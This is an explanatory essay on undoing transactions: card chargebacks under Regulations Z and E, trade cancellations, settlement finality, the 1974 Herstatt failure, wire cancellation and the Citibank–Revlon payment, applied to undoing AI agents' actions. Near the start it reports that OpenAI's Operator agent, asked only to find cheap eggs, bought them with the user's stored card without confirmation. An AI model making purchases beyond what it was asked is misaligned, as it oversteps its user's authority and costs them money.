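# Cancelled trades, reversed payments and the undoing of AI agents' actions

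## What it means to undo a transaction

Payment systems and financial markets have rules for reversing some mistaken or fraudulent transactions. Card networks can return a disputed payment to the cardholder, which is called a chargeback. Stock exchanges cancel some trades made at absurd prices. In 2016 the developers and users of Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers), changed its rules to recover money that an attacker had taken from an investment fund called the DAO. The same problem arises in new settings with AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions such as buying, editing files or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. Some of their actions are mistakes that the user would like to undo.

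In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, described a purchase he had not requested. He had asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. According to his column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart, a grocery delivery service where Fowler had logged in and had a credit card on file. It bought a dozen there for $13.19. Delivery, service and priority fees, a tip and a bag charge brought the bill to about $31, and Fowler learned of it from an alert on his phone. Operator should have asked him to confirm first. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

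Suppose Fowler had wanted to undo the purchase. He could have meant any of four things.

Undoing a transaction can mean stopping it before it is complete. A confirmation prompt does this before the order is placed. AARP, the American association for older people, reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT, in agent mode, asks permission before it makes a purchase or sends an email. A cancel button can stop a grocery order slightly later, until somebody has picked the items off the shelf. In both cases nothing has changed hands, so nobody has to return anything.

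He could have meant voiding the purchase, which means declaring that it never bound the parties. An exchange does this when it cancels a trade. Voiding changes only the parties' rights and obligations, so if the eggs are already in Fowler's refrigerator, someone still has to collect them or write them off.

He could also have meant restoring things to how they were before the purchase. In computing, returning a system to an earlier recorded state is called a rollback. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point to software that lets an agent's operator do this, though they use "rollback" more widely, for any voiding or undoing of what an agent did. It is useful to keep the narrow sense separate because restoring a record and voiding a contract fail in different ways. Instacart could in principle return its whole database to the minute before Operator clicked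 "buy", but that would also erase every order other customers had placed since, and the delivery worker would still have made the trip.

Or he could have meant compensation, a new action that offsets the old one without erasing it. The usual forms are a refund and an ordinary return, in which the sale stands and a second transaction sends the goods and money back. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that the retailer's terms treat whatever a customer's authorized AI agent buys as authorized by the customer, but that the company says its normal return policy still applies. The customer can therefore return the goods but can't claim that there was no sale.

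### The gap between agreeing and settling

The cost of undoing a transaction depends heavily on how far it has got. A share trade happens in two steps. First, a buyer and a seller agree on a price and a quantity, and each becomes the other's counterparty. The shares and the money move later, in a step called settlement. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the CPMI, a committee of central banks, defines settlement as the discharge of an obligation under the terms of the contract.

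A payment can settle and appear in someone's account without being final. In a provisional transfer, as the glossary defines it, one or more parties keep a right, by law or by agreement, to revoke the transfer. Final settlement is irrevocable and unconditional, and the law determines when it occurs. After that moment, neither one party alone nor the system's operator can revoke the transaction.

The gap between agreeing a trade and settling it lets people sell what they do not yet hold and buy with cash that has yet to arrive. Technology is not the reason for the gap, according to *What Is Atomic Settlement?* (2022), a post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog. The gap also allows netting, so a dealer who buys 1,000 shares and sells 900 of the same shares during a day needs to take delivery of only 100. If every trade settled the instant it was agreed,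 both sides would need the full amounts in place beforehand, and much of today's trading could not happen.

The gap also has drawbacks, chiefly the risk that a counterparty fails before it delivers, and American regulators have shortened it several times. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, cut the standard settlement time from five business days after the trade to three under a 1993 rule, to two in 2017, and then to one (SEC, 2023). Firms had to comply with the one-day standard by 28 May 2024 (FinanceFeeds, *SEC shortens settlement cycle to T+1*).

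A mistaken trade is easiest to cancel before settlement, when the two sides hold only promises that an exchange can delete from its books. After settlement, somebody has to recover actual money or securities, and the recipient may have spent them, passed them on or gone bankrupt. The classic example of the danger of half-finished settlement is Herstatt, a German bank that regulators closed in 1974 after it had received Deutsche Marks from its counterparties but before it had paid them the dollars it owed. Liberty Street Economics recounts that the counterparties, who could not simply take back what they had paid, took the loss.

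Even when cancelling a trade is cheapest, before any shares or money have moved, it can cost one side money. Suppose a seller means to offer 1,000 shares at $10 each but types $1. A buyer takes them, believes the shares are hers, and a minute later sells 1,000 to a customer at $9, for an expected profit of $8,000. The exchange then cancels the mistaken trade. The seller keeps shares worth $10,000 that had nearly gone for $1,000, and is $9,000 better off than if the trade had stood. The buyer still owes her customer 1,000 shares and has to buy them at the market price of $10. This turns her $8,000 profit into a $1,000 loss, leaving her $9,000 worse off. She has borne a replacement cost, which is the cost of replacing a lost contract at the current market price.

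Undoing a transaction becomes more disruptive as soon as anyone relies on it, which can happen before settlement. *Policies on Error Trades* (2005), a consultation report from IOSCO, the international organization of securities regulators, describes how the price of an erroneous trade is broadcast to the whole market, where other traders act on it and it can trigger orders that execute automatically at a preset price. In an electronic market, people who had no part in the mistake may have traded on that price within seconds.

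### Why finality has value

Many useful things happen only because people expect a payment or a trade to stand. A merchant ships goods once she has the money because she expects to keep it. A trader who has bought shares may hedge by taking a second position that gains if the shares lose value. If the purchase is then cancelled, the trader is left with only a bet that the shares will fall. A bank lends against securities that a borrower has just received, but it would be foolish to do so if a stranger could claim them back the following week.

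The economists Kahn and Roberds (2002) call finality "critical to decentralized exchange", meaning exchange among parties whom no central authority coordinates. Their argument is about chains of credit. If Ann pays Ben, and Ben uses the money to pay Carla, then doubt about Ann's payment also casts doubt on Ben's payment to Carla. A rule that extinguishes Ann's debt for good at a definite moment keeps doubt about her payment from affecting later ones. It also determines in advance who bears the loss if someone in the chain defaults.

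Kahn and Roberds treat finality as a matter of degree. They observe that check payments are generally tentative, with the risk often falling on a single party. Card payments are generally more final than checks, even though cardholders can dispute charges, and the participants share the liability. The right degree of finality for a given kind of payment depends on a trade-off between its benefits and the cost of erroneous or fraudulent transfers. In their view, better technology may improve this trade-off, but finality remains the service that a payment system provides.

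A right to undo a transaction protects the party that holds it but puts the other party at risk. Chan and colleagues point out that online merchants would struggle to predict demand if the rate at which customers' orders were undone varied widely. IOSCO notes that brokers may charge extra to cover uncertainty about whether a trade is final. The people protected therefore bear some of the burden themselves, through higher fees or, presumably, longer waits before sellers ship.

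The risk is larger if the holder can choose when to use the right. A trader who could cancel any purchase by calling it a mistake would keep the purchases that rose in price and cancel the ones that fell, so every counterparty would in effect be giving the trader free insurance. IOSCO's list of exchange practices includes a power to refuse cancellation when the request looks like an attempt to "game" the rules.

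Even an honest user may grow careless if mistakes are easy to undo. This is an example of moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else bears the consequences of their mistakes. Chan and colleagues expect that easy undoing would give developers less reason to build good oversight into their AI agents, and users less reason to watch them. They argue from incentives and offer no measurements, so the size of the effect is an open question. IOSCO applies the same reasoning to human traders, noting that an exchange may want to encourage care by refusing to cancel a trade merely because it was a mistake. But moral hazard can also arise when payments can't be reversed, because a merchant or bank that never has to give money back has little reason to check who is paying, or whether the customer meant to.

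### Five questions about any reversal

Arrangements for undoing transactions can be very different, but they can be compared on the same few points: who may order the reversal, what test applies, what the time limit is, who bears the loss, and what remains unrepaired. IOSCO surveyed exchanges for its 2005 report and received 28 replies, which covered most of these points. The exchanges had rules on who could ask for a cancellation, the criteria and deadline for it, how losses were allocated, and third parties whose own trades depended on the mistaken one.

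The power to order a reversal may belong to the two parties jointly, one of them alone, the system's operator, a court, or a large group of participants acting together. Some exchanges can cancel a trade on their own initiative, while others must wait for a request. An operator with this power can correct errors that the parties would never settle between themselves, but it also comes under pressure from everyone with a bad trade.

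Some tests for whether to undo a transaction rely on arithmetic and others on judgment. IOSCO found that most futures exchanges set a "no-bust" range around the prevailing price and generally let any trade inside it stand, even if it was a mistake. Traders can therefore work out in advance which trades are likely to stand, but some real mistakes go uncorrected. A test of what the person intended or authorized catches more of those mistakes, but someone has to weigh the evidence. Fowler's egg purchase would probably have stood under a price test, since $13.19 for a dozen is expensive but not absurd. A test of authority fits the case better but is harder to apply, because he had given Operator access to an account with a working card but had asked it only to look.

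Time limits for undoing a transaction balance how quickly other people come to rely on it against how long mistakes take to notice. Fowler knew within minutes because his phone alerted him. A customer without such alerts might not find out until a monthly statement arrived, and by then a deadline short enough for a stock exchange would have passed.

A reversal usually moves a loss rather than eliminating it. In the example of the mistyped price, the seller saved $9,000 and the buyer lost the same amount. With the eggs, Fowler, Instacart, the grocer or OpenAI has to pay for a delivery that nobody ordered. The loss can also be split. Chan and colleagues suggest an approach borrowed from insurance, in which users who want the right to roll back an agent's actions would pay a premium or bear part of each loss, which would keep some of the incentive to be careful.

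What remains unrepaired is the easiest of the five to overlook, because a reversal can work as intended and still leave people worse off. Those people may include third parties. IOSCO said it was unclear how far third parties could obtain compensation, or get out of their own trades, after an error or its cancellation. Some effects also lie outside any ledger. Chan and colleagues give the example of physical harm caused by an agent that operates a robot. Nobody can undo that harm, so they suggest prevention or compensation instead. They also list leaking sensitive information among the actions that rollback might address, which seems optimistic, because deleting a message that an agent sent in error does not make people who have already read it forget what it said.

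## Card chargebacks since 1974

Congress gave American credit card holders a legal right to dispute charges in October 1974, when it passed *The Fair Credit Billing Act* (1974) as part of *Public Law 93-495* (1974). The Act's stated purpose was to protect consumers against "inaccurate and unfair credit billing and credit card practices." In *Statement by the President* (1974), which the White House released after he signed the bill, President Gerald Ford described computers that repeatedly billed people incorrectly and sometimes failed to respond to their inquiries.

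Another problem was that the issuer, the bank that provides the card, pays the merchant and then collects from the cardholder. A customer who had promised to pay a garage next week could refuse if the repair turned out badly, but one who had used a card owed the money to a bank that had no part in the repair. The Los Angeles Times, in *Consumers Hold Strong Hand in Charge Cards* (1985), explained that the Act put some responsibility on the issuer so that the consumer would not have to pay the bank while the dispute was open.

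The detailed rules are in Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 and its amendments, including the Fair Credit Billing Act. A cardholder can object that someone used the card without authority, that the bill contains an error, or that the merchant has not fixed a problem with the goods or services. These grounds overlap, but each has its own conditions and limits.

### Unauthorized use, billing errors and claims over the goods

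A thief's purchase is the simplest case. *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a part of Regulation Z published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, defines unauthorized use as use by someone other than the cardholder who has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from whose use the cardholder gets no benefit. The cardholder's liability can't exceed $50 or the value of what the thief obtained before the issuer learned of the problem, whichever is less. The cardholder is not liable at all if the thief used only the card number, for instance to order something online, because the issuer then had no way to identify the person who placed the order.

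The $50 cap on a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use has no deadline. The issuer also bears the burden of proof, as Furletti and Smith (2005) explain in *The Laws, Regulations, and Industry Practices That Protect Consumers*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. To hold the cardholder liable, the issuer must show either that she authorized the use or that it has met the conditions for charging her up to $50.

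Cases are harder when the cardholder trusted the person who used the card. Suppose a man lends his brother his card for a tank of gas and the brother also buys a television. Furletti and Smith would treat the television as unauthorized, since they list use beyond the permission given as a typical example. But under the CFPB's official comment on the rule, a cardholder who hands over a card and authorizes its use is liable even for purchases that exceed that authority, unless he has already told the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. The comment is the better guide to the current rule, and the rule also matters for AI agents that hold a user's card details.

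Billing errors have stricter deadlines. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, they include unauthorized charges, arithmetical mistakes, payments that the issuer failed to credit, and charges for goods that the consumer did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, such as goods delivered late, in the wrong quantity or to the wrong address. The cardholder does not have to contact the merchant first, but the issuer must receive her written notice within 60 days after it sent the first statement that showed the error. A phone call does not preserve this right, though an issuer can agree to accept electronic notices.

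The issuer must then acknowledge the notice, investigate, and either correct the account or explain in writing why it believes the statement was right, as the U.S. Supreme Court summarized in *American Express Co. v. Koerner* (1981). Regulation Z allows 30 days for the acknowledgment and two complete billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, for the rest. In the meantime, the cardholder may withhold the disputed amount. The issuer may not try to collect it, report her as delinquent for not paying it, or close her account because she used the procedure in good faith, but it may count the amount against her credit limit.

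An issuer that misses the final deadline generally has to credit the cardholder. It also cannot take back a credit it has already given for the alleged error, even if it later obtains evidence that no error occurred. It can, however, recover a duplicate credit if the merchant has also refunded the cardholder.

Poor quality in something the consumer has accepted is not a billing error. If a shop sends a coat in the wrong color and the customer refuses it at the door, she can report a billing error. If she keeps the coat and the lining tears within a week, she has to rely on the rule about claims against the merchant. That rule lets her raise against the card issuer the claims and defenses she has against the shop under state law, except tort claims (claims for wrongs such as negligence).

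Several conditions narrow this right. The cardholder must first have tried in good faith to settle the dispute with the merchant. The purchase must have cost more than $50 and taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address, although these two limits do not apply if, for example, the issuer and the merchant are the same company. She can withhold only what she still owes for the purchase, so paying the bill in full ends the right. State law determines where an online sale took place, and Furletti and Smith say it is usually wherever the buyer was at the time, so most online purchases would meet the location requirement.

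The Los Angeles Times reported the same $50 and 100-mile limits in 1985. Because of inflation, the right has come to cover many purchases that would have cost too little to qualify then.

### Weaker rights for debit cards

A debit card takes money directly from a bank account, so its holder has no bill she can refuse to pay. Her protections come from a different statute, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, and its implementing rule, Regulation E. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) lists the errors that the rule covers, including unauthorized and incorrect transfers, bookkeeping mistakes and cash machines that dispense the wrong amount. Unlike the credit card rules, the list does not include goods that never arrived or were defective. If a debit card holder authorized a payment for the correct amount and the seller sent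 nothing, the dispute is between her and the seller.

Delay is also riskier for the consumer, whose liability rises with time under *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR, the federal government's online code, version current to June 2026). A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. If she doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she can be liable for all the later transfers that a timely report would have prevented, with no dollar limit.

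Suppose a thief takes $100 in the first two business days after a cardholder notices that her debit card is missing, and another $300 before she calls the bank a few days later. She is liable for $50 of the first $100. If the bank can show that an earlier call would have prevented the later theft, she is also liable for the $300, for a total of $350. With a credit card, she would have been liable for at most $50.

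Debit card holders have a stronger right to provisional credit than credit card holders. A credit card issuer may credit the disputed amount while it investigates, but Regulation Z doesn't require it. Regulation E gives a bank ten business days to investigate. Benton explains that a bank that needs longer usually has to credit the account provisionally and let the consumer spend the money, although it can hold back up to $50 if it has reason to think an unauthorized transfer occurred. The bank then has 45 calendar days from the consumer's notice to finish, or 90 for a debit card purchase at a point of sale. The consumer can also start the process by phone, although the bank may ask her to confirm in writing.

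The difference makes sense because a credit card holder keeps her cash while the issuer investigates, whereas a debit card holder may need the missing $400 for rent. If the bank finds that no error occurred, it can remove the provisional credit, but for five business days it must honor checks and preauthorized payments that the credit would have covered, without charging overdraft fees.

### How a $100 dispute moves between the banks

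Regulation Z determines what the issuer owes the cardholder. Issuers get the money back from the merchant through chargebacks, under rules that Visa and Mastercard write for the banks in their networks. Furletti and Smith described the procedure in 2005, based on interviews with people in the industry, and the fees and stage names below date from then.

Suppose Maya pays $100 by credit card for a jacket from an online shop, and it never arrives. She contacts her card issuer, which will typically ask her to contact the shop first. Legally, she could skip this step because non-delivery is a billing error. If the shop does not help, the issuer usually asks for a written account and supporting evidence, such as her order confirmation. It may then credit her account provisionally.

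The issuer then assigns the dispute to a category, which the network labels with a reason code so the merchant knows what it has to answer. Furletti and Smith give examples from one large payment processor: services not rendered, goods not as described, defective merchandise, a cancelled order, and refusal to accept a return. The category determines what evidence is useful. A delivery record is relevant if Maya says the jacket never came, but it proves almost nothing if she says the jacket came with a broken zipper.

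Before filing a chargeback, the issuer might contact the shop and try to settle, since a chargeback costs the banks about $10 to $25 in network fees. If that fails, the issuer notifies the shop's bank electronically and charges that bank $100. The shop's bank then takes the money from the shop.

The shop can accept the chargeback or contest it, in this case with a courier's record and perhaps a photograph of the parcel at Maya's door. The issuer weighs the shop's evidence against hers, then either tells her that it can't reverse the charge or presses the claim again. In 2005 Visa called this second attempt "pre-arbitration" and Mastercard called it a "second chargeback." If the shop refused again, the case went to arbitrators at the card network, and the loser typically paid a fee of $400 or more. Few disputes got that far, because it made little sense to risk $400 over a $100 jacket and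 many merchants thought the arbitrators favored consumers.

By law, Maya's issuer has to resolve the billing error within two billing cycles, whatever stage its dispute with the shop's bank has reached. If it credits her in time and the courier's record arrives after the deadline, it can't reverse the credit. Furletti and Smith found that some issuers let customers keep the money even after losing to the merchant, and that how much help a customer got depended partly on how long and how profitable her relationship with the bank had been.

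Somebody also has to bear the loss when a merchant goes bankrupt. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported that the law was unsettled for failed airlines, whose stranded passengers did not want to pay for flights that would never leave. Under the CFPB's current comment, a cardholder with a valid claim can take it directly to the issuer without filing in the merchant's bankruptcy. The banks then have to recover the money from a company that may have none.

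### What Visa and Mastercard add to the law

The network rules cover some disputes that the statute leaves out. If Maya had received the jacket but discovered a defect only after paying her card bill, she would have lost her legal right to withhold payment, but the issuer could still have tried a chargeback. The issuer could also have tried one for a $40 purchase, or for one made 500 miles from home in another state, where she would have had no such right.

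Chargebacks also allowed more time than billing-error notices did. Suppose Maya buys the jacket on 1 March and the first statement showing the charge goes out on 31 March. Her billing-error notice must arrive by 30 May. In 2005 issuers could generally file a chargeback up to 120 days after the transaction, which would be 29 June for Maya. For an airline ticket or a cruise, the networks counted the 120 days from the date of the service.

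The most widely advertised addition is "zero liability," a promise that cardholders will pay nothing for fraudulent purchases. It is worth at most $50 on credit cards, where the law already caps the cardholder's loss at that amount, but can be worth far more on debit cards. The promise also came with conditions that the legal cap lacks. Visa allowed an exception for gross negligence, and Mastercard excluded customers who had reported two or more unauthorized events in the past year.

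A cardholder can enforce her statutory rights against a reluctant bank, but network rules and internal bank policies do not have the force of law, and the companies can change them without telling consumers. Furletti and Smith found that some issuers filed only the chargebacks that Regulation Z required, so their customers had narrower protection than Visa cardholders whose banks filed more.

### What a dispute costs the merchant

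Suppose the shop spent $80 on buying and selling Maya's $100 jacket, leaving a margin of $20, and its bank charges $20 for each dispute. If the shop loses the dispute, it refunds her $100 and still has to cover the $80 it spent and the $20 fee. It is $100 worse off than if it had never made the sale, and it needs the profit on five undisputed sales to recover. With a margin of only $5, it would lose $115 and need 23 such sales.

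If the bank keeps the fee even when the merchant wins, the fee uses up the whole $20 margin on the sale. The merchant also has to pay for the time the employee spent looking up the courier's record.

An honest merchant might therefore pay a doubtful claim. Suppose Maya complains to the shop before calling her bank. If the shop refunds her immediately, it loses $80, assuming it doesn't get the jacket back. If it refuses and she disputes the charge, it can spend $15 of staff time on a defense, losing $15 in total if it wins and $115 if it loses. Fighting is better on average only if the shop's chance of winning is above 35%. A merchant with good delivery records may have a better chance than that, while one that sells downloads or advice may have little evidence to show an arbitrator.

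Networks also penalize merchants that attract too many disputes. Furletti and Smith noted that these merchants could face heavy fees and lose the ability to accept cards, which could close an online shop. Visa's current scheme, the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, began in 2025. It combines fraud reports and disputes into one ratio and applies to merchants' banks as well as to merchants, so a bank has its own reason to drop a merchant with a bad record.

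These penalties make sense, because a shop that regularly takes money and ships nothing should not be able to treat chargebacks as an ordinary expense. But the number of disputes is a crude measure of misconduct, because it also rises when thieves use stolen cards at an honest shop or when its customers are dishonest.

### Friendly fraud and the difficulty of counting it

Merchants call it friendly fraud when a cardholder disputes a purchase that they made and have no valid complaint about. People were already worried about it in 1985, when Dawn Tindal, a Visa administrator, told the Los Angeles Times that a knowledgeable person could take advantage of the system, for instance by disputing a hotel bill after getting home. An official of the Los Angeles Better Business Bureau expected claims to multiply enormously if every cardholder learned of this "weapon."

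A person may honestly but mistakenly dispute a charge because the company name on the statement is unfamiliar. One of the CFPB's examples is a consumer who says a transaction never occurred when only the seller's name was wrong.

The same rule suggests ways for an issuer to check a claim, including comparing the purchase with the customer's usual spending, looking at where the goods went, and asking what she knows about the person who used the card. The issuer may ask for a signed statement, but not one under penalty of perjury, and it may not reject a claim automatically because she refuses to file a police report. These limits protect victims who can't produce paperwork, but they also let some false claims through.

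Strict demands for proof can block valid claims. Furletti and Smith recount a case reported in the Philadelphia Inquirer in which a merchant overbilled a woman for a telephone purchase. Her issuer refused to process a chargeback because she had no receipt, but the merchant had never given her one.

Card payments are so numerous that even a low dispute rate produces many disputes. *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* (Sonbuchner, 2021) cites a Federal Reserve count of 131.2 billion debit and credit card payments in 2018, worth $7.08 trillion. If cardholders had disputed one payment in a thousand, an illustrative rate, there would have been about 131 million disputes. An industry observer cited by Furletti and Smith estimated in 2002 that processing disputes cost issuers between $1 billion and $2 billion a year.

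Newer estimates of dispute volumes, merchant win rates and friendly fraud come mostly from companies that sell dispute services. These companies have useful records, but they benefit if merchants think the problem is large, and their clients may not resemble other merchants. Win rates also depend on which disputes are counted. If a merchant receives 100 disputes, contests the 40 with the best evidence and wins 20, its win rate is 50% of the disputes it contested or 20% of all those it received. Neither rate measures how many of the 100 customers were telling the truth, because either side can lose a valid case for lack of evidence, such as a parcel scan or a receipt. Estimates of friendly fraud based on merchants' own judgments of their customers deserve little weight.

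### Whether chargebacks built trust in cards

Chargebacks may have helped cards spread by making it safer to pay strangers. Tindal argued this in 1985, pointing out that cardholders have recourse if they don't get what they paid for, while people who pay in cash have none. The argument is most plausible for remote purchases, where the buyer usually pays before seeing the goods. A good test would compare similar shoppers with and without dispute rights. The available evidence, from the history of American cards, is rougher and mixed.

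Few cardholders in 1985 knew the rules existed, according to the same Better Business Bureau official, and few questioned charges at all. Most people are therefore unlikely to have chosen cards because of the rules, though they may still have trusted cards because problems tended to get fixed. A Bank of America executive told the Los Angeles Times that customers expect someone to correct a situation that doesn't seem right.

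Debit cards are a second reason for doubt, because they became popular even though their users had weaker legal rights than credit card users. The share of American households using them rose from 20% in 1995 to 54% in 2003, according to Furletti and Smith. By 2003 consumers were making more purchases with debit cards (16.2 billion) than with credit cards (14.8 billion). Evidently a card could become popular without strong statutory rights. But about 60% of debit transactions ran over the Visa and Mastercard networks, whose own rules added some of the missing protections. The average debit purchase was also much smaller, about $37, compared with $88 for credit cards. Shoppers may have preferred the better-protected card for larger purchases, or they may have wanted to borrow the money.

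Merchants object that they pay for this trust without controlling it. The cardholder's bank, which wants to keep its customer, decides whether to press the claim. The usual reply is that merchants can best prevent disputes, by describing goods accurately, keeping proof of delivery and answering complaints, and that buyers who have already paid have little other leverage. Merchants can also encourage customers to pay in ways that are less likely to be reversed, and the 1974 law stopped card issuers from forbidding discounts for cash.

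This reply is convincing for a shop that sent the wrong coat, but much weaker for one that sent the right coat to a customer who lies about it, because better service would not have prevented the loss. In a later paper of the same series, also titled *The Laws, Regulations, and Industry Practices That Protect Consumers*, Furletti (2005) found that the protections were a significant expense for banks and consumers as well as merchants, and that they made it harder to encourage schemes to reduce fraud. A cardholder who pays nothing when a thief uses her card has little reason to accept an extra security step at the checkout.

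## Bank transfers that are final, and refunds for mistakes and fraud

Banks that send each other large sums have mostly wanted payments that nobody can take back. In the summer of 1974 the New York banks briefly gave themselves a right to recall payments, and banks in other countries objected within weeks.

The German bank Herstatt closed in 1974 after taking in Deutsche Marks and before paying out the dollars it owed. Norman (2015), in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*, reconstructs what happened next from the Bank of England's files. Herstatt was only the 35th largest bank in Germany, but after it lost its licence on 26 June, New York banks held back outgoing payments until the accounts funding them had enough money. With so many banks waiting to be paid first, the clearing process nearly froze, and on two or three days it ran until 1 a.m.

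On 1 July the New York Clearing House, through which the city's banks settled payments with one another, changed its rules so that a bank could release a payment and still recall it the next morning. This made international payments through New York provisional for a day. The change was meant to encourage banks to pay out sooner.

Banks rarely used the new right to recall payments. Charles Coombs of the New York Federal Reserve told fellow central bankers that banks were recalling only two or three payments a day, all involving small banks. But since any payment might be recalled, nobody could safely rely on one until the next day. This created the chain of doubt that Kahn and Roberds describe. Some continental banks began to send sterling to London on condition that the matching dollars arrived in New York, and the London clearing banks refused these payments. On 16 July the London banks'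 chairman, Sir John Prideaux, asked New York to abolish the recall right. A week later, Dutch bankers asked it to reconsider the right.

It is hard to say how much of the damage the recall rule caused. Schroders, a London bank, told the Bank of England that raising six-month deposits now took half a day instead of five minutes, but it blamed Herstatt's failure. Fear of another failure would probably have made banks cautious under any rule.

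Over the next three decades, central banks and regulators tried to prevent half-finished exchanges instead. In real-time gross settlement, each payment is settled separately and becomes final during the day, so the recipient does not have to wait for a batch to clear. For currency trades, CLS Bank provides payment-versus-payment, in which one currency is paid out only if the other is too. Herstatt's counterparties would have kept their marks under such a system. But neither reform forces a nervous bank to pay promptly. Norman points to delays in CHAPS, the UK's main system for large payments, in the days before the government rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland in October 2008.

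Payments also need protection from bankruptcy law. Suppose a court opens insolvency proceedings against a bank at 3 p.m., and the law treats them as having begun at midnight. The payments the bank made that morning could be void, even though the recipients may already have used the money to pay others. The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 prevents this in the payment and securities systems it covers. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Banks* (1998), transfer orders are irrevocable once they have entered a system, and insolvency proceedings may not apply retroactively. Each system's rules set the moment after which nobody can revoke an order.

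The directive also protects netting. If Bank A owes Bank B €100 million and B owes A €90 million, they can settle with a single payment of €10 million. Without this protection, a liquidator of Bank A might demand the full €90 million from B and leave B to claim its €100 million alongside A's other creditors.

A recipient may still have to return the money. The directive's preamble permits claims to recover a payment, for example after fraud or a technical error, as long as they do not revoke the transfer order or unwind the netting. A bank that sends €5 million to the wrong company can therefore sue the company for that amount, but the original transfer stands.

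### When a sender can cancel an American wire

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law adopted by the states, governs wire transfers. A wire is a chain of payment orders. The payer instructs her bank, which may instruct another bank, and so on until an order reaches the recipient's bank. Under New York's version, published in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, a sender can cancel an order on her own only if the bank receives her notice in time to act on it before accepting the order.

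After that, she needs the bank's agreement, unless the rules of the transfer system allow cancellation without it. If the bank has already sent its own order to the next bank in the chain, that order has to be cancelled too.

Once the recipient's bank has accepted the order, it can be cancelled only if that bank agrees and the order was either unauthorized or the result of one of three kinds of mistake: a duplicate, a payment to someone not entitled to it, or a payment of too much. Suppose a furniture company owes a supplier $50,000. It may be able to cancel a wire if it sends the $50,000 twice, sends $500,000, or pays a different firm with a similar name. It can't cancel just because it has since found a cheaper supplier, even if the first supplier's bank agrees.

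The recipient's bank has good reason to refuse, because if it agrees to cancel after paying its customer, it has to get the money back from that customer, and it can do so only as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows. Article 4A offsets this risk by making the sender liable for the bank's losses and expenses, including legal fees, even if the cancellation fails, unless the parties or the system's rules provide otherwise. A cardholder's bank, by contrast, can start a chargeback without asking the merchant's bank for permission.

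### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

A sender who can't cancel a wire may still be able to sue the recipient for restitution, meaning the return of money the recipient has no right to keep. Citibank had to sue after it accidentally sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon in August 2020.

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan that Revlon had taken out in 2016, collecting payments from the company and passing them on to the lenders. *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, describes the error. Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for new debt, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far, about $7.8 million. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then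 divert the $894 million of principal to an internal account. To divert it, staff had to enter the internal account's number in three fields, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, but they filled in only PRINCIPAL.

Three people had to approve the payment, but all three misunderstood the fields in the same way. The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not give the amount. The employee who saw it was expecting the interest to go out, so he clicked "yes."

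He noticed the discrepancy during a routine check the next morning, and his colleagues at first blamed the software. That afternoon Citibank began asking the lenders to return the principal. Investment managers acting for about 200 of them sent back roughly $385 million. Ten managers representing another 126 lenders kept about $500 million.

They had a lot to gain, because Revlon appeared to be insolvent and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. At that price, $500 million of the debt was worth only about $100 million to $150 million.

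In 2021 federal district judge Jesse Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money. New York law normally requires people to return mistaken payments unless they have relied on them so heavily that repayment would be unjust. But under an exception called discharge for value, a creditor can keep a mistaken payment of a debt if it has not misled the payer and has no notice of the mistake.

New York's highest court had adopted this exception in 1991, in *Banque Worms v. BankAmerica International*. A bank had sent nearly $2 million to one of its client's creditors after the client told it to pay someone else. The court let the creditor keep the money, reasoning that people who receive what they are owed, and know of no error, should be able to treat the transfer as final. It considered the ruling consistent with Article 4A, which the state had recently adopted partly to make wire transfers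 fast and final.

Furman thought Revlon's lenders were in the same position. Each had received what Revlon owed it, to the penny. Revlon had repaid other debts a few months earlier despite being short of cash, and it had a billionaire backer, Ronald Perelman. Furman also thought the lenders could reasonably assume that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had not made an unprecedented mistake of nearly $1 billion.

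The Second Circuit disagreed in September 2022, on two grounds. One was that the lenders were not yet entitled to the money, because Revlon did not have to repay the loan until September 2023. The debt in *Banque Worms*, by contrast, was already due.

The other ground was that the lenders had notice of the mistake. Even if they did not know about it, they had notice if the facts would have led a prudent person to ask questions and the answers would have revealed the error. The court listed four warning signs. Citibank had not told the lenders in advance that Revlon would repay early, although the contract required this. Revlon seemed unable to find $900 million. It could have retired much of the loan for far less by buying it on the market. Four days before the payment, it had offered to exchange some of its other debt to stop this loan from falling due ahead of schedule. None of the ten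 managers called Citibank or Revlon to ask about the payment.

The lenders had no incentive to ask, because a phone call would not have helped them keep a mistaken payment. The court therefore imagined a prudent person who stood to lose something if the payment was a mistake and could avoid the loss by asking. This test is stricter than whether the lenders' belief was reasonable, which was Furman's main concern. Someone who is 80% sure that a payment is genuine might reasonably believe it is, but would still call before spending the money if an error could cost her a fortune.

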